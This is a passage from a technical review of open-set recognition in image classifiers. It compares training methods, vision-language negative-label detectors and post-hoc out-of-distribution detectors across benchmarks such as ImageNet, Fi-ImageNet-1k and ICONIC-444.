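2. The same layers process every image, and similar images get similar feature vectors, so the pedestrians' vectors become shorter too.
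3. Short vectors produce small, nearly equal logits. Many pedestrians now score as low as mannequins, and the system rejects them.
4. Vectors near zero also lie close to each other, so the classifier confuses pedestrians with any other known class that has shrunk.
5. The loss is an average over all images. Training can sacrifice one or two classes if the overall separation of known images from known unknowns improves.

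A post-hoc detector can't repair this, because it receives the same overlapping features.

The effect is easy to see in handwritten characters. Van den Bergh and colleagues used the ten digits as known classes, the letters a to m as known unknowns and n to z as unseen classes. A handwritten "i" or "l" often looks like a 1, and a "g" can look like a 9. The table shows the share of each digit that the system accepted and labelled correctly, as a range from the worst to the best of five detectors.

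| Training | Digit 1 | Digit 9 | Other digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 94.1–97.6% | 89.5–91.9% | 86.7–97.9% |
| Extra class | 67.0–94.8% | 92.4–95.6% | 95.2–99.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 65.7–86.6% | 94.2–97.2% | 96.7–99.8% |
| Objectosphere | 58.1–88.7% | 93.6–95.3% | 97.7–99.6% |

Outlier exposure and Objectosphere shortened the vectors of both 1 and 9, but only recognition of 1 got worse. Recognition of 9 and the eight other digits was better than with known classes only, so an average over all ten would hide most of the loss on 1. With the extra class, at least one detector did badly on 1, which suggests that the extra class reduces the problem without removing it.

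The same link between feature length and recognition appeared on ImageNet. For each known class in P3, van den Bergh and colleagues compared the average feature length with the share of images that the system accepted and labelled correctly. Under outlier exposure and Objectosphere, feature length explained up to 38% of the differences in this share between classes. On P1, whose known unknowns resemble the known classes less, the figure was often below 10%. It reached 80% on small CIFAR tests, but those had only four known classes, so that number is not very informative.

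### Why an extra class holds up better

With outlier exposure, the network can only represent a mannequin between the known classes, most easily with a vector near zero. An extra class adds a new direction, so the network can separate mannequins from pedestrians without shortening the vectors for either.

Cross-entropy also rewards long vectors for both. Let C be the number of outputs, and let g be the amount by which the correct logit leads the next highest for each unit of feature length. The correct class is certain to get a probability above 1 − ε if:

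‖f‖ > [log((1 − ε) / ε) + log(C − 1)] / g

With three road classes plus "unknown", C is 4. For a probability of 90%, the numerator is 2.20 + 1.10 = 3.30, so with g = 0.5 a length above 6.6 is enough. Larger weights would raise g and allow shorter vectors, but standard training penalises large weights. Outlier exposure does not require high confidence for a known unknown, so its loss does not keep the mannequin's vector long.

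### Small tests and large ones

Van den Bergh and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch to avoid pretraining on the unseen classes. For the CIFAR+50 test, they added 50 further CIFAR-100 classes as known unknowns. The table gives the area under the OSCR curve. In the ImageNet columns, the first number is for the highest softmax probability and the second is for GHOST, which fits one Gaussian per class. The CIFAR+50 column gives only the softmax result.

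| Training | CIFAR+50 | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 90.4% | 75.6% / 77.1% | 64.9% / 69.1% | 78.1% / 78.8% |
| Extra class | 96.3% | 77.5% / 78.2% | 68.5% / 72.2% | 77.8% / 79.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.2% | 77.4% / 77.8% | 66.9% / 67.6% | 77.7% / 77.8% |
| Objectosphere | 96.2% | 77.7% / 78.0% | 67.8% / 68.1% | 78.1% / 78.3% |

On CIFAR+50, all three methods tied, gaining almost 6 points each. On P3 with softmax, none of them improved. The methods differ more with GHOST because it depends on feature length. On P2, the extra class scored 3.1 points higher than known classes only, while outlier exposure scored 1.5 points lower. With PostMax, which divides the top logit by the feature length, Objectosphere scored 76.9% on P3, compared with 78.9% for known classes only.

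The paper concludes that small tests with known unknowns do not predict large-scale performance. The table supports this, and the design of the small test may explain why. In CIFAR+50, the known classes come from CIFAR-10, while the known unknowns and the unseen classes both come from CIFAR-100, so a network could do well just by learning to tell the two datasets apart. The known classes also look little like the known unknowns, so shrinking one group does not harm the other.

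Some of the ImageNet differences are too small to be strong evidence, because the table for those protocols doesn't show variation across repeated training runs. Repeating the P2 experiment with a transformer, Swin-B, gave a similar ranking.

The case for the extra class is weaker at a fixed threshold. The next table gives the operational open-set accuracy (OOSA), for which van den Bergh and colleagues used the known unknowns as surrogates.

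| Training and score | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only, softmax | 83.7% | 76.4% | 78.2% |
| Extra class, softmax | 79.0% | 65.2% | 70.7% |
| Known classes only, GHOST | 87.5% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Extra class, GHOST | 89.0% | 79.0% | 78.5% |

With softmax, adding the extra class lowered performance by 5 to 11 points, probably because of how the threshold was set. A network trained on the known unknowns gives them very low scores, so even a lenient threshold rejects them in validation. Classes that the network didn't train on score higher and are accepted as known. GHOST avoided most of the loss, but the extra class then helped only on P1. Engineers who use an extra class should therefore set the threshold with images from classes that the network didn't train on.

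### The keyboard and the porcupine

Li and colleagues judged the extra class much less favourably. They trained a ResNet-18 on two known classes from CIFAR-100, keyboard and porcupine, and an "unknown" class made up of pictures of cups and skyscrapers. They tested it on the remaining classes and used a language model to measure how similar the classes were to each other.

The network correctly put bottles and cans in the "unknown" class, because they resemble cups. It failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the "unknown" class. Li and colleagues conclude that an extra class works only when its training examples closely resemble the unknowns that will appear in use.

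Both results can hold because the experiments gave the network very different classes to learn from. Li and colleagues supplied two classes of known unknowns, neither similar to a porcupine. A network can separate porcupines from cups and skyscrapers by detecting whether the image shows an animal, but that would not exclude a hamster. P1 to P3 supply between 31 and 97 classes, chosen for their closeness to the known ones. To separate dogs from wolves or foxes, a network has to learn what is particular to dogs, which may also help it reject things that resemble none of these animals. This would explain why the extra class helped on P1, whose unseen classes are not animals.

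The studies also had different aims. Van den Bergh and colleagues compared training methods by their average over many unseen classes, and that average can rise by 3 points even if the detector fails completely on some of them. Li and colleagues looked for the classes on which detection failed. For a road system, the practical lesson is to collect known unknowns that closely surround each known class, such as mannequins, statues and scarecrows for pedestrians. Even then, Li and colleagues consider the required coverage unrealistic for driving, because the unknown objects are different each time.

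To test outlier exposure, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a broad collection of small outlier photographs. Detection of new classes improved on most tests, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. The training also reduced accuracy on the known classes, by more than 10% when covariate shift had changed the images. Training a classifier to have low confidence on unfamiliar images can also lower its confidence on known classes in unusual conditions, such as a pedestrian in fog.

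### Comparing an image with words

Image-text models such as CLIP let an engineer describe other classes in words, without collecting pictures of them. They learn from captioned images on the internet. One network turns an image into a vector, another turns text into a vector, and training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together. To classify a picture, the engineer supplies a list of class names, and the model picks the name whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. The engineer can change the list without retraining the model.

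Most detectors for these models start from a weight for each name:

a(image, name) = exp(cosine similarity / τ)

The constant τ is usually 0.01, which turns small differences in similarity into large differences in weight. MCM, short for maximum concept matching, is the softmax score under another name:

MCM score = largest weight of any known name / sum of the weights of all known names

Suppose a photograph of a deer has a similarity of 0.20 to "pedestrian", 0.18 to "car" and 0.17 to "truck". A similarity gap of 0.02 multiplies the weight by 7.4, so "pedestrian" gets 84.4% of the total weight and the deer passes most thresholds as a pedestrian.

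Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that these models remain closed-set, however broad their training, because they are given a finite list of class names. They define an unknown as any object whose name the engineer left off that list. If "deer" isn't on the list, a deer is unknown to the model, even though its training images probably included thousands of them.

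One study tested six models on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, running each photograph twice. The first run used all 1,000 class names. The second left out the photograph's correct class, so every answer was wrong. With a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers from the first run, only about half of all accepted answers were correct (46% to 58%, using each model's best score). These figures imply that the models accepted roughly 53% to 69% of the photographs whose class name was missing.

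Newer models have reduced the problem only somewhat. In 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight models on the confusable unknowns of Fi-ImageNet-1k, including three from 2025 (SigLIP 2, MetaCLIP 2 and Perception Encoder). They used only the names of the known classes and took the best result from seven scoring methods for each model. FPR@95 was 87.0% for a small CLIP model, 76.3% for MetaCLIP 2 and 71.8% for SigLIP 2. GL-MCM, which also compares parts of the image with the names, was the best method for four of the eight models.

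### Adding names to reject

NegLabel, a 2024 method, gives the model a second list. Its entries, called negative labels, name things outside the known classes. The detection score is the share of the total weight that falls on known names:

score = sum of a over known names / (sum of a over known names + sum of a over negative labels)

Whether the detector flags the deer as an unseen class depends on the choice of negative labels. Suppose the deer's similarity is 0.15 to "mattress", 0.16 to "ladder", 0.23 to "horse" and 0.27 to "deer".

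| Negative labels | Score of the deer |
|---|---|
| "mattress" and "ladder" | 97.9% |
| "horse" | 5.6% |
| "deer" | 0.1% |

The detector can reject an unseen object even if the label it matches is wrong. For example, it can reject a deer because "horse" describes the deer better than "pedestrian" does. Words far from the object in meaning hardly change the score.

The original NegLabel takes its negative labels from WordNet, keeping the entries least similar to any known class name so that known images don't match them. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested this choice by changing only the source of the negative labels, while keeping the same eight models and 1,000 known names.

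| Negative labels | Number of names | Mean FPR@95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 77.8% |
| WordNet entries far from every known class | 5,000 | 74.6% |
| Outlier categories suggested by a language model (EOE, which also changes the formula slightly) | 500 | 70.2% |
| Close relatives of each known class | about 19,600 | 58.6% |
| WordNet entries and close relatives | about 24,600 | 58.8% |
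| The true names of the unknowns | 522 | 13.8% |

GPT-5.4 generated the list of close relatives by naming 20 near siblings of every known class, and any that were themselves known classes were removed. This list outperformed WordNet and EOE on all eight models. Many unknown classes in Fi-ImageNet-1k are such siblings, and a list of names chosen to be far from "dog" is unlikely to include another breed of dog.

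The last row is an oracle, since nobody can list the right names before the unknowns appear. Given those names, SigLIP 2 accepted only 6.0% of the unknowns, against 51.3% with the close relatives. The image vectors therefore contain most of the information needed to separate these unknowns from known classes, but in practice the detector lacks the right names.

The 45-point gap between the close relatives and the oracle probably overstates what a better list could achieve, because the oracle's list is short as well as correct. A list long enough to cover everything a camera might see would contain many names that also fit known images, and the threshold would have to drop to keep accepting those images. When Rozumnyi and colleagues merged ten rounds of generated names, giving about 74 per class, mean FPR@95 rose to 60.9%. The test may also favour the generated list a little, because the annotators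 who named the unknowns had consulted descriptions written by GPT-5.4.

On other test sets the best source of names changed. The cells give mean FPR@95 over the same eight models.

| Test set | WordNet | Close relatives | Both | True names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 40.4% | 5.2% | not available |
| Places | 47.7% | 73.4% | 63.1% | not available |
| NINCO | 44.9% | 50.4% | 40.7% | 5.3% |
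| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 62.3% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 22.9% |

WordNet did far better on plants and scenes, which have few close relatives among the known classes. Over 13 test sets other than Fi-ImageNet-1k, the two lists together averaged 46.8%, WordNet alone 47.2% and the close relatives alone 58.3%. A road system would need both kinds of name, with "mannequin" and "statue" to avoid mistaking such objects for pedestrians, and "mattress" and "ladder" to cover objects unlike any known class.

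Another possible remedy is to add every noun in the dictionary to the list of answers the model can give. Miller and colleagues tried a version of this by adding WordNet classes related to the ImageNet classes, but not their closest relatives. As the list grew, the models labelled known images less accurately and became worse at separating correct answers from unknowns. The added names do harm when the model can choose them as answers, whereas NegLabel uses such names only to reject images.

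Even meaningless names can help a model reject unknown objects. Miller and colleagues generated random strings of two to eight letters, such as "braxl", and rejected any image that matched one of them better than any real class name. With 2,500 strings, the ImageBind model wrongly labelled 22,872 of the 50,000 photographs whose true name was missing from the list, down from all 50,000. But when the list included every true name, adding the strings reduced the model's accuracy from 76.8% to 68.4%, because about 4,000 photographs of known objects matched a string better than their own name.

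## Measured performance, from easy to hard unknown classes

The number of unknowns a system misses depends on the unknowns, the classifier and the detector, and published results often vary all three at once. In a September 2026 comparison, Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 post-hoc detectors on eight ImageNet classifiers with 15 sets of unknowns, so the effect of each factor can be examined separately.

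### One classifier, many kinds of unknown

All results in the table use the same classifier, EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight. Each figure is the best result from any of the 21 detectors on that set, so the FPR@95 and AUROC figures may come from different detectors. The last column repeats the FPR@95 test on the small samples from which Bitterwolf and colleagues had removed every picture containing a known object.

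| Unknowns | FPR@95 | AUROC | Best detector by FPR@95 | FPR@95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 99.8% | ViM | 0.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% | 98.8% | Mahalanobis++ | 4.3% |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 96.7% | Mahalanobis++ | already clean |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 96.2% | NECO | already clean |
| Places | 25.3% | 94.6% | NNGuide | 9.2% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 30.0% | 92.1% | NECO | 7.3% |
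| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 33.1% | 92.7% | ViM | 24.0% |
| Species | 40.2% | 88.4% | Mahalanobis | 15.1% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 48.2% | 83.3% | NAC | 35.7% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 84.2% | Mahalanobis++ | already clean |

NECO measures how much of the feature vector lies in the main subspace of the training features. NNGuide multiplies the classifier's confidence by the image's similarity to stored training images. NAC checks how well the training images covered each unit's range of activation.

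With a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, the system accepts about 1 in 80 plant images as known objects, but 426 of the 655 images (65%) in Fi-ImageNet-1k. A single figure for "unknown detection" therefore depends heavily on which unknown classes are tested. The range looks smaller when measured by AUROC, which also reverses the order of the last two sets.

Cleaning changes the results most for the Semantic Shift Benchmark. On the full sets, the hard classes look barely harder than the easy ones (33.1% against 30.0%), because pictures of known objects hide most of the difference. On the cleaned samples, the gap is almost 17 points. The samples have only 208 and 151 images, but sampling error alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large.

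Choosing the best detector separately for each set makes these figures look better, and a further result from Rozumnyi and colleagues indicates roughly how much this can matter. With relative Mahalanobis++ fixed in advance, the gap between Fi-ImageNet-1k and the next hardest set is 12.0 points instead of 16.8. That puts the next hardest set at about 53%, compared with 48% for the detector chosen specifically for it.

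Fi-ImageNet-1k is small, and it is hard because it consists of images that human labellers once mislabelled. Examples include a black-footed cat labelled "lynx", a diesel locomotive labelled "electric locomotive" and, more oddly, a cloud-filled sky labelled "wool".

### Changing the classifier

Each cell in the next table again shows the best detector's result. ResNet50 was trained only on ImageNet-1K, while ViT-B/16 and EVA02-L were first trained on the labels of the larger ImageNet-21K. DINOv3-7B, which has 6.7 billion weights, was trained on about 1.7 billion images without labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues kept its weights fixed and trained only a classification layer on top.

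| Unknowns (FPR@95) | ResNet50 | ViT-B/16 | EVA02-L | DINOv3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 31.4% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| NINCO | 59.4% | 24.2% | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 64.1% | 33.5% | 18.8% | 38.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 73.1% | 49.9% | 33.1% | 51.4% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2% | 69.0% | 65.0% | 64.4% |

Replacing ResNet50 with EVA02-L, a better classifier, removes 96% of the misses on plants, 72% on NINCO and 55% on the hard Semantic Shift classes, but only 19% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, whose unknown classes most resemble the known ones.

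EVA02-L's advantage on ImageNet-OOD and the Semantic Shift Benchmark, both drawn from ImageNet-21K, may come partly from pretraining on the "unseen" classes. ViT-B/16 also beats DINOv3-7B on both sets, although DINOv3-7B is clearly better on NINCO, most of which comes from other sources. This suggests that pretraining on the test classes helps, but it can't explain all of EVA02-L's advantage, because ViT-B/16 trained on the same labels and does much worse than EVA02-L.

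Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 22 more classifiers on Fi-ImageNet-1k, bringing the total to 30. The best FPR@95 for each classifier ranged from 82.9% for a small EfficientNet down to 64.4% for DINOv3-7B. Size made little difference among the top models. DINOv3-7B has 22 times as many weights as EVA02-L, but its FPR@95 was only 0.6 points lower, a difference of four images.

Broader training looks more useful than size. In each of seven pairs of classifiers with the same design, one was trained on ImageNet-21K first and the other was not. The broader training lowered FPR@95 in all seven pairs, by 1.3 to 10.7 points and by 4.7 on average. In two more pairs, which started from the image-text model CLIP, adding a stage of training on 12,000 ImageNet classes lowered FPR@95 by more than 3 points and changed accuracy by no more than 0.6. More accurate classifiers tended to miss fewer unknowns, with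 plenty of exceptions (the correlation between accuracy and FPR@95 across the classifiers was −0.61).

### Changing the detector

This comparison varies the detector and keeps the unknown classes fixed. All figures are FPR@95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k, where random guessing would score 95%.

| Detector | ResNet50 | EVA02-L | DINOv3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 85.8% | 70.5% | 80.2% |
| Maximum logit | 87.0% | 67.8% | 71.6% |
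| Energy | 88.9% | 67.2% | 70.8% |
| ReAct with energy | 96.9% | 66.7% | 71.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 91.5% | 75.3% | 84.0% |
| ViM | 87.0% | 68.2% | 79.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 91.0% | 66.7% | 93.0% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 82.3% | 65.0% | 74.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 80.2% | 65.0% | 64.4% |

Replacing ResNet50 with EVA02-L lowers FPR@95 by about 15 points, whether the detector is the maximum softmax probability or relative Mahalanobis++. Replacing the softmax score with relative Mahalanobis++ lowers it by 5 to 6 points on either classifier. Changing the classifier therefore accounts for nearly three quarters of the improvement from making both changes.

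DINOv3-7B is an exception to this pattern. With the softmax score, it accepts 80.2% of the unknowns, the same share as the far smaller ResNet50 with its best detector. Switching to relative Mahalanobis++ lowers this by almost 16 points, to the lowest figure in the comparison. DINOv3-7B's features contain information about new classes that the softmax score doesn't use.

The performance of distance-based detectors also depends on how the distance is computed. On DINOv3-7B, plain Mahalanobis distance is close to guessing, at 93.0%. Dividing the features by their length lowers this to 74.8%, subtracting the distance to the overall Gaussian instead lowers it to 70.2%, and doing both lowers it to 64.4%. On EVA02-L, both corrections together improve the result by less than 2 points.

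Detectors from the Mahalanobis family came first on six of the eight classifiers. NAC came first on SwinV2-B, and ViM on DINOv2, an earlier relative of DINOv3. The winners' leads over the runners-up were small, at most 2.8 points and only 0.1 on SwinV2-B. On EVA02-L, the best detector from outside the family was ReAct, 1.7 points behind the winner, or 11 of 655 images.

A consistent detector can still be a sensible choice when its lead is small. Averaged over the eight classifiers, relative Mahalanobis++ accepted 70.3% of the unknowns, compared with 73.3% for the energy score and 78.4% for the maximum softmax probability. Picking the best detector separately for each classifier lowers the average to 69.7%, only 0.6 points better on this set than using relative Mahalanobis++ throughout. However, one would need these same results to know to choose relative Mahalanobis++.

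### Held-out classes within one dataset

Most of the ImageNet comparisons take their unknowns from other datasets. In October 2026, Gursoy and Mansard instead tested their detector, TriScore, by holding out classes from four small datasets. TriScore combines an energy score with measures of how close the image lies to a boundary between classes and how much the classifier's probabilities change when the image is flipped or cropped. The table gives only AUROC because Gursoy and Mansard define FPR@95 the other way round, as the share of known images rejected when the system catches 95% of unknowns.

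| Detector | CIFAR-10, 6 known classes | CIFAR-100, 50 known | TinyImageNet, 20 known | MNIST digits, 6 known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 87.4% | 83.1% | 72.7% | 96.2% |
| DICE | 83.5% | 81.1% | 74.6% | 92.4% |
| Energy | 84.8% | 82.1% | 73.7% | 97.8% |
| Maximum logit | 84.7% | 82.1% | 73.6% | 97.7% |
| Maximum softmax | 85.5% | 80.5% | 71.7% | 96.1% |
| TriScore | 86.1% | 80.6% | 70.3% | 97.0% |

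Nearest neighbours led on both CIFAR splits, tying with another detector on CIFAR-10. DICE, which ignores the less important weights in the classification layer, led on TinyImageNet but was second from last of all 16 detectors on the digits. Averaged over the four splits, nearest neighbours got 84.9% and the maximum logit 84.6%. That is very little reward for storing and searching the training features. (ASH and SCALE gave exactly the same results as the energy score on every split, so their adjustments probably had no effect at the settings used.)

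Here too, the classifier mattered more than the detector. On TinyImageNet, most of the detectors scored within about 3 points of each other. The maximum logit reached 73.6%, more than 9 points below the 83.0% it reached with the carefully trained 2021 network on splits of the same size.

*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) is a much larger, industrial test, with photographs of more than 3.1 million objects falling past the camera of a prototype sorting machine. Its 444 classes include nuts, grains, beans and sweets, and also glass, stones and other things that don't belong in food. Every object appears against the same blue background under the same lights, so a detector can't use the source of a picture to tell known from unknown. People checked about 64,000 images by hand and found 25 unexpected objects, fewer than 1 in 2,000.

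They built four classification tasks: 7 almond classes, 12 wheat varieties, 29 kinds of seed and kernel, and 324 kinds of food. In each task, the near unknowns are food classes left out of training and the far unknowns are non-food objects. They trained a ResNet-18 and a small transformer from scratch on every task, so neither model had been trained on the unknown classes. The table averages over tasks and classifiers. FPR@99 is the share of unknowns accepted when the threshold accepts 99% of known images. They added this stricter requirement because throwing away 5% of good food is unacceptable in a sorting plant.

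| Detector | Near, FPR@95 | Near, FPR@99 | Far, FPR@95 | Far, FPR@99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 35.7% | 54.6% | 19.8% | 36.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 43.8% | 65.5% | 33.6% | 57.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 45.3% | 64.3% | 42.5% | 60.6% |
| ViM | 45.4% | 66.8% | 32.4% | 56.6% |
| Energy | 59.8% | 78.7% | 48.6% | 69.8% |
| SCALE | 60.9% | 80.7% | 46.6% | 70.2% |
| Maximum softmax | 68.8% | 87.8% | 60.7% | 82.5% |

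GRAM records which activations rise together at many layers, and scores a new image by how far it departs from the training pattern. It came first on every kind of unknown and had no settings to tune. Feature-based detectors lead by much more here than on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Even so, at the stricter threshold GRAM accepts more than half of the near unknowns as known, with classifiers that are 93% to 96% accurate on their known classes. The conditions are also favourable, with one object per picture and steady light.

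### Does any detector rank first?

On EVA02-L, Mahalanobis++ had the lowest FPR@95 on 7 of the 15 sets of unknowns, and no other detector was best on more than two, so it is a reasonable default for that classifier. However, cleaning changed which detector was best on 7 of the 11 sets that had a cleaned sample. Some of those changes are probably due to chance, because the samples contain so few pictures.

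Sampling noise has less effect on the full rankings. Rozumnyi and colleagues repeatedly drew 655 images from each of the larger sets and ranked all 21 detectors on each draw. These rankings had an average correlation of at least 0.95 with the ranking on the whole set. A small test set is therefore enough to separate good detectors from bad ones, but not to choose reliably among the top few.

The ranking of detectors can change completely when the classifier changes. Gursoy and Mansard compared detectors on four ImageNet classifiers with the same five sets of unknowns, including NINCO and the hard Semantic Shift classes. SCALE was the best on ResNet-50, but its mean AUROC on the transformer ViT-B/16 was only 67%. ASH's was 52%, barely better than guessing. GEN, which measures how widely the classifier spreads its probabilities, was the best on the convolutional network RegNet. CADRef, which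 compares an image's features with the average for its predicted class, was the best on both transformers and had the highest average over the four classifiers, 87.1%.

A detector's leaderboard position may guarantee little about its performance elsewhere. NNGuide led the ImageNet-1K ranking of OpenOOD, a widely used collection of detectors and tests, when Rabinowitz and colleagues chose it as a main comparison for their detector GHOST. On MAE-H, a large transformer trained only on ImageNet-1K, NNGuide's AUROC was 55% on NINCO and 52% on the hard Semantic Shift classes. The maximum softmax probability reached 83% and 75%, and GHOST reached 91% and 81%. GHOST did poorly on DenseNet-121, an older network whose features fit GHOST's Gaussian assumption less well.

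The industrial images also reverse the ranking published for ImageNet, where ASH, SCALE and ReAct led and the feature-based detectors trailed. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that controlled photographs give compact, well-separated groups of features, which distances describe well. On their images, the spread between classes was 3.7 times the spread within classes, against 1.3 times on ImageNet. The networks differed too, with ResNet-18 used for their images and ResNet-50 for ImageNet, so the images may not account for the whole difference. But the ranking also shifted within their own data. On the task with 324 food classes, the detectors that modify activations began to overtake nearest neighbours, ViM and Mahalanobis distance.

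A detector's performance can depend strongly on how the classifier was trained. On the almond task, ViM accepted 84% of near unknowns with a small ConvNeXt trained from scratch, 31% with the same design pretrained on ImageNet, and 23% with a larger pretrained version. With two pretrained vision transformers, it accepted more than 50%. GRAM accepted 33% to 37% with all five networks, so ViM beat it only with the pretrained ConvNeXts.

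These studies don't settle which detector is best overall, partly because none of them tests all the leading detectors together. Rozumnyi and colleagues did not test GRAM, CADRef or GHOST. The ICONIC-444 comparison leaves out Mahalanobis++, and Gursoy and Mansard included no Mahalanobis detector. For a new system, the evidence supports testing several detectors on the exact classifier it will use, with unseen classes similar to those it is expected to encounter.

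### What an average hides

All the figures so far pool the known classes. Rabinowitz and colleagues asked how evenly a detector treats them. They set the threshold so that the system accepted 10% of unknowns, then calculated the correct classification rate (CCR) for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes separately. Their measure of inequality is the coefficient of variation:

variation = standard deviation of CCR across classes / average CCR across classes

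Suppose a road system accepts and correctly labels 90% of cars, 80% of trucks and 40% of pedestrians. The average is 70% and the standard deviation is 26 points, so the variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average, is 0.38. The maximum softmax probability had this variation on OpenImage-O, its best result in the table. The measured figures all use MAE-H.

| Unknowns | GHOST | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Energy | NNGuide |
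|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| NINCO | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 2.18 |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 1.35 |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 2.28 |

With 50 test images per class, chance alone would produce a coefficient of variation of about 0.09 if every class had a true rate of 70%, so the differences between classes are mostly real. Some of them come from the classifier, which is better at some classes than others before any detector rejects images. As the threshold tightens, GHOST keeps the variation close to its starting level, while the other detectors increase it. Part of GHOST's advantage comes from its higher average, because the coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the average.

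The maximum softmax probability did particularly well on the tenth of classes that the classifier recognised best. As the threshold rose, it rejected images from the worst-recognised tenth much faster. FPR@95 doesn't show this difference because it fixes only the overall share of known images accepted. If pedestrians make up a tenth of the known images, a system can reject half of them and still accept 95% of known images, provided it accepts every car and truck.

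Acceptance rates vary just as much between unseen classes. On the almond task with ResNet-18, GRAM accepted 93.4% of rye flakes and 79.4% of blanched peanuts, both of which look somewhat like pieces of almond. It also accepted 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts, which a person would spot immediately.

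## Why internal features can fail to reveal a new class

A person sees at once that a cigarette butt is not an almond because they have learned about far more than almonds. A classifier is trained only to tell its known classes apart, and training strengthens a feature when doing so lowers the loss on those classes. The features therefore capture a property that distinguishes a new class only if that property also helps with the known classes, or by chance.

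Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, describes this failure in terms of information. Naming one of k classes takes about log₂ k bits, or under 2 bits for three classes and about 10 for 1,000. A network can therefore classify perfectly and still discard nearly everything else about the image.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, which it classified with 95% accuracy. They tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the class averages, separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. In a plot of the features along their two main directions, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats. Fur and a face are enough to tell a cat from a truck, so the network probably never had to learn what distinguishes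 a cat from a dog.

The example has two possible explanations. The features may contain no difference between dogs and cats, or they may contain one that Mahalanobis distance fails to pick up. A plot of 2 directions out of 512 can't show which is correct. A better detector can fix only the second problem.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Detectors do catch many new classes. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that the maximum logit detects them mainly because new objects lack familiar features. On this view, the network represents very little of what is new about the object.

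Suppose the logit for "pedestrian" is the sum of four features (legs, upright torso, head and arms), each with a weight of 2. A clear pedestrian activates all four at 1, which gives a logit of 8. A deer activates "legs" at 1 and, because of its neck, "upright torso" at 0.5, which gives a logit of 3. The antlers don't affect the logit because no feature responds to them. The system rejects the deer because its pedestrian logit is too low.

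An experiment by Dietterich and Guyer supports this. They trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and counted the features with an activation above 1 in each image. Images of the known classes had about 10 such features on average, and images of the other four classes had 6.

Their main experiment tests whether the missing activations belong to the object or to its background:

1. They trained a classifier on eight classes from PASCAL VOC, a photograph collection in which annotators had outlined every object, and held out seven others, including cars, cats and sofas. They added ImageNet pictures to enlarge the training set.
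2. They made a copy of each known image with the object heavily blurred and the background untouched.
3. They compared each feature's activation in the two versions. A fall means that the feature responds to something on the object, and a rise means that it responds to something being absent.
4. For each of 857 images from the held-out classes, they calculated how much each type of feature lowered the top logit, compared with an average known image of the predicted class.

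The table gives the result for the image with the lowest maximum logit.

| The feature responds to | Its weight for the predicted class | Amount taken off the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Something present on the object | positive | 6.23 |
| Something absent from the object | negative | 1.11 |
| Something present on the object | negative | 0.13 |
| Something absent from the object | positive | 0.05 |

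The first row, familiar features that failed to activate, accounts for 83% of the total. Across all 857 images, this type of feature explained nearly all the variation in the detection score. Features in the third row could have provided evidence of novelty, but they contributed almost nothing. For example, a feature for hooves could have had a negative weight for "pedestrian" and lowered the logit when a deer appeared.

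The hypothesis also explains which new classes go undetected, namely those that share most of their features with a known class. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, uses the term "familiarity trap" for classifiers' tendency to confidently mistake the new classes most similar to known ones for those known classes.

### How the predictions held up

Dietterich and Guyer derived and tested three predictions. The first was that the maximum logit would outperform Mahalanobis distance, because a logit uses only the features relevant to its class, while the distance uses all features for every class. As predicted, the maximum logit's AUROCs were much higher.

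| Known classes | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 from CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | 59.7% |
| 10 from CIFAR-100 | 75.7% | 54.0% |
| 6 from ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet | 81.4% | 45.4% |
| ImageNet-1K, easy unseen classes | 81.8% | 63.5% |
| ImageNet-1K, hard unseen classes | 73.2% | 51.5% |

Later tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues count against this prediction. Versions of the distance that correct for feature length beat the maximum logit on most of the ImageNet classifiers tested. The 2022 result therefore seems to reflect a weakness of the uncorrected distance more than a general rule about features.

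The second prediction was that hiding part of a known object would cause false alarms. Blurring the known objects lowered the AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%. This is weaker support than it seems, because a blurred patch is also unusual, and a detector that responded to novelty might reject it too.

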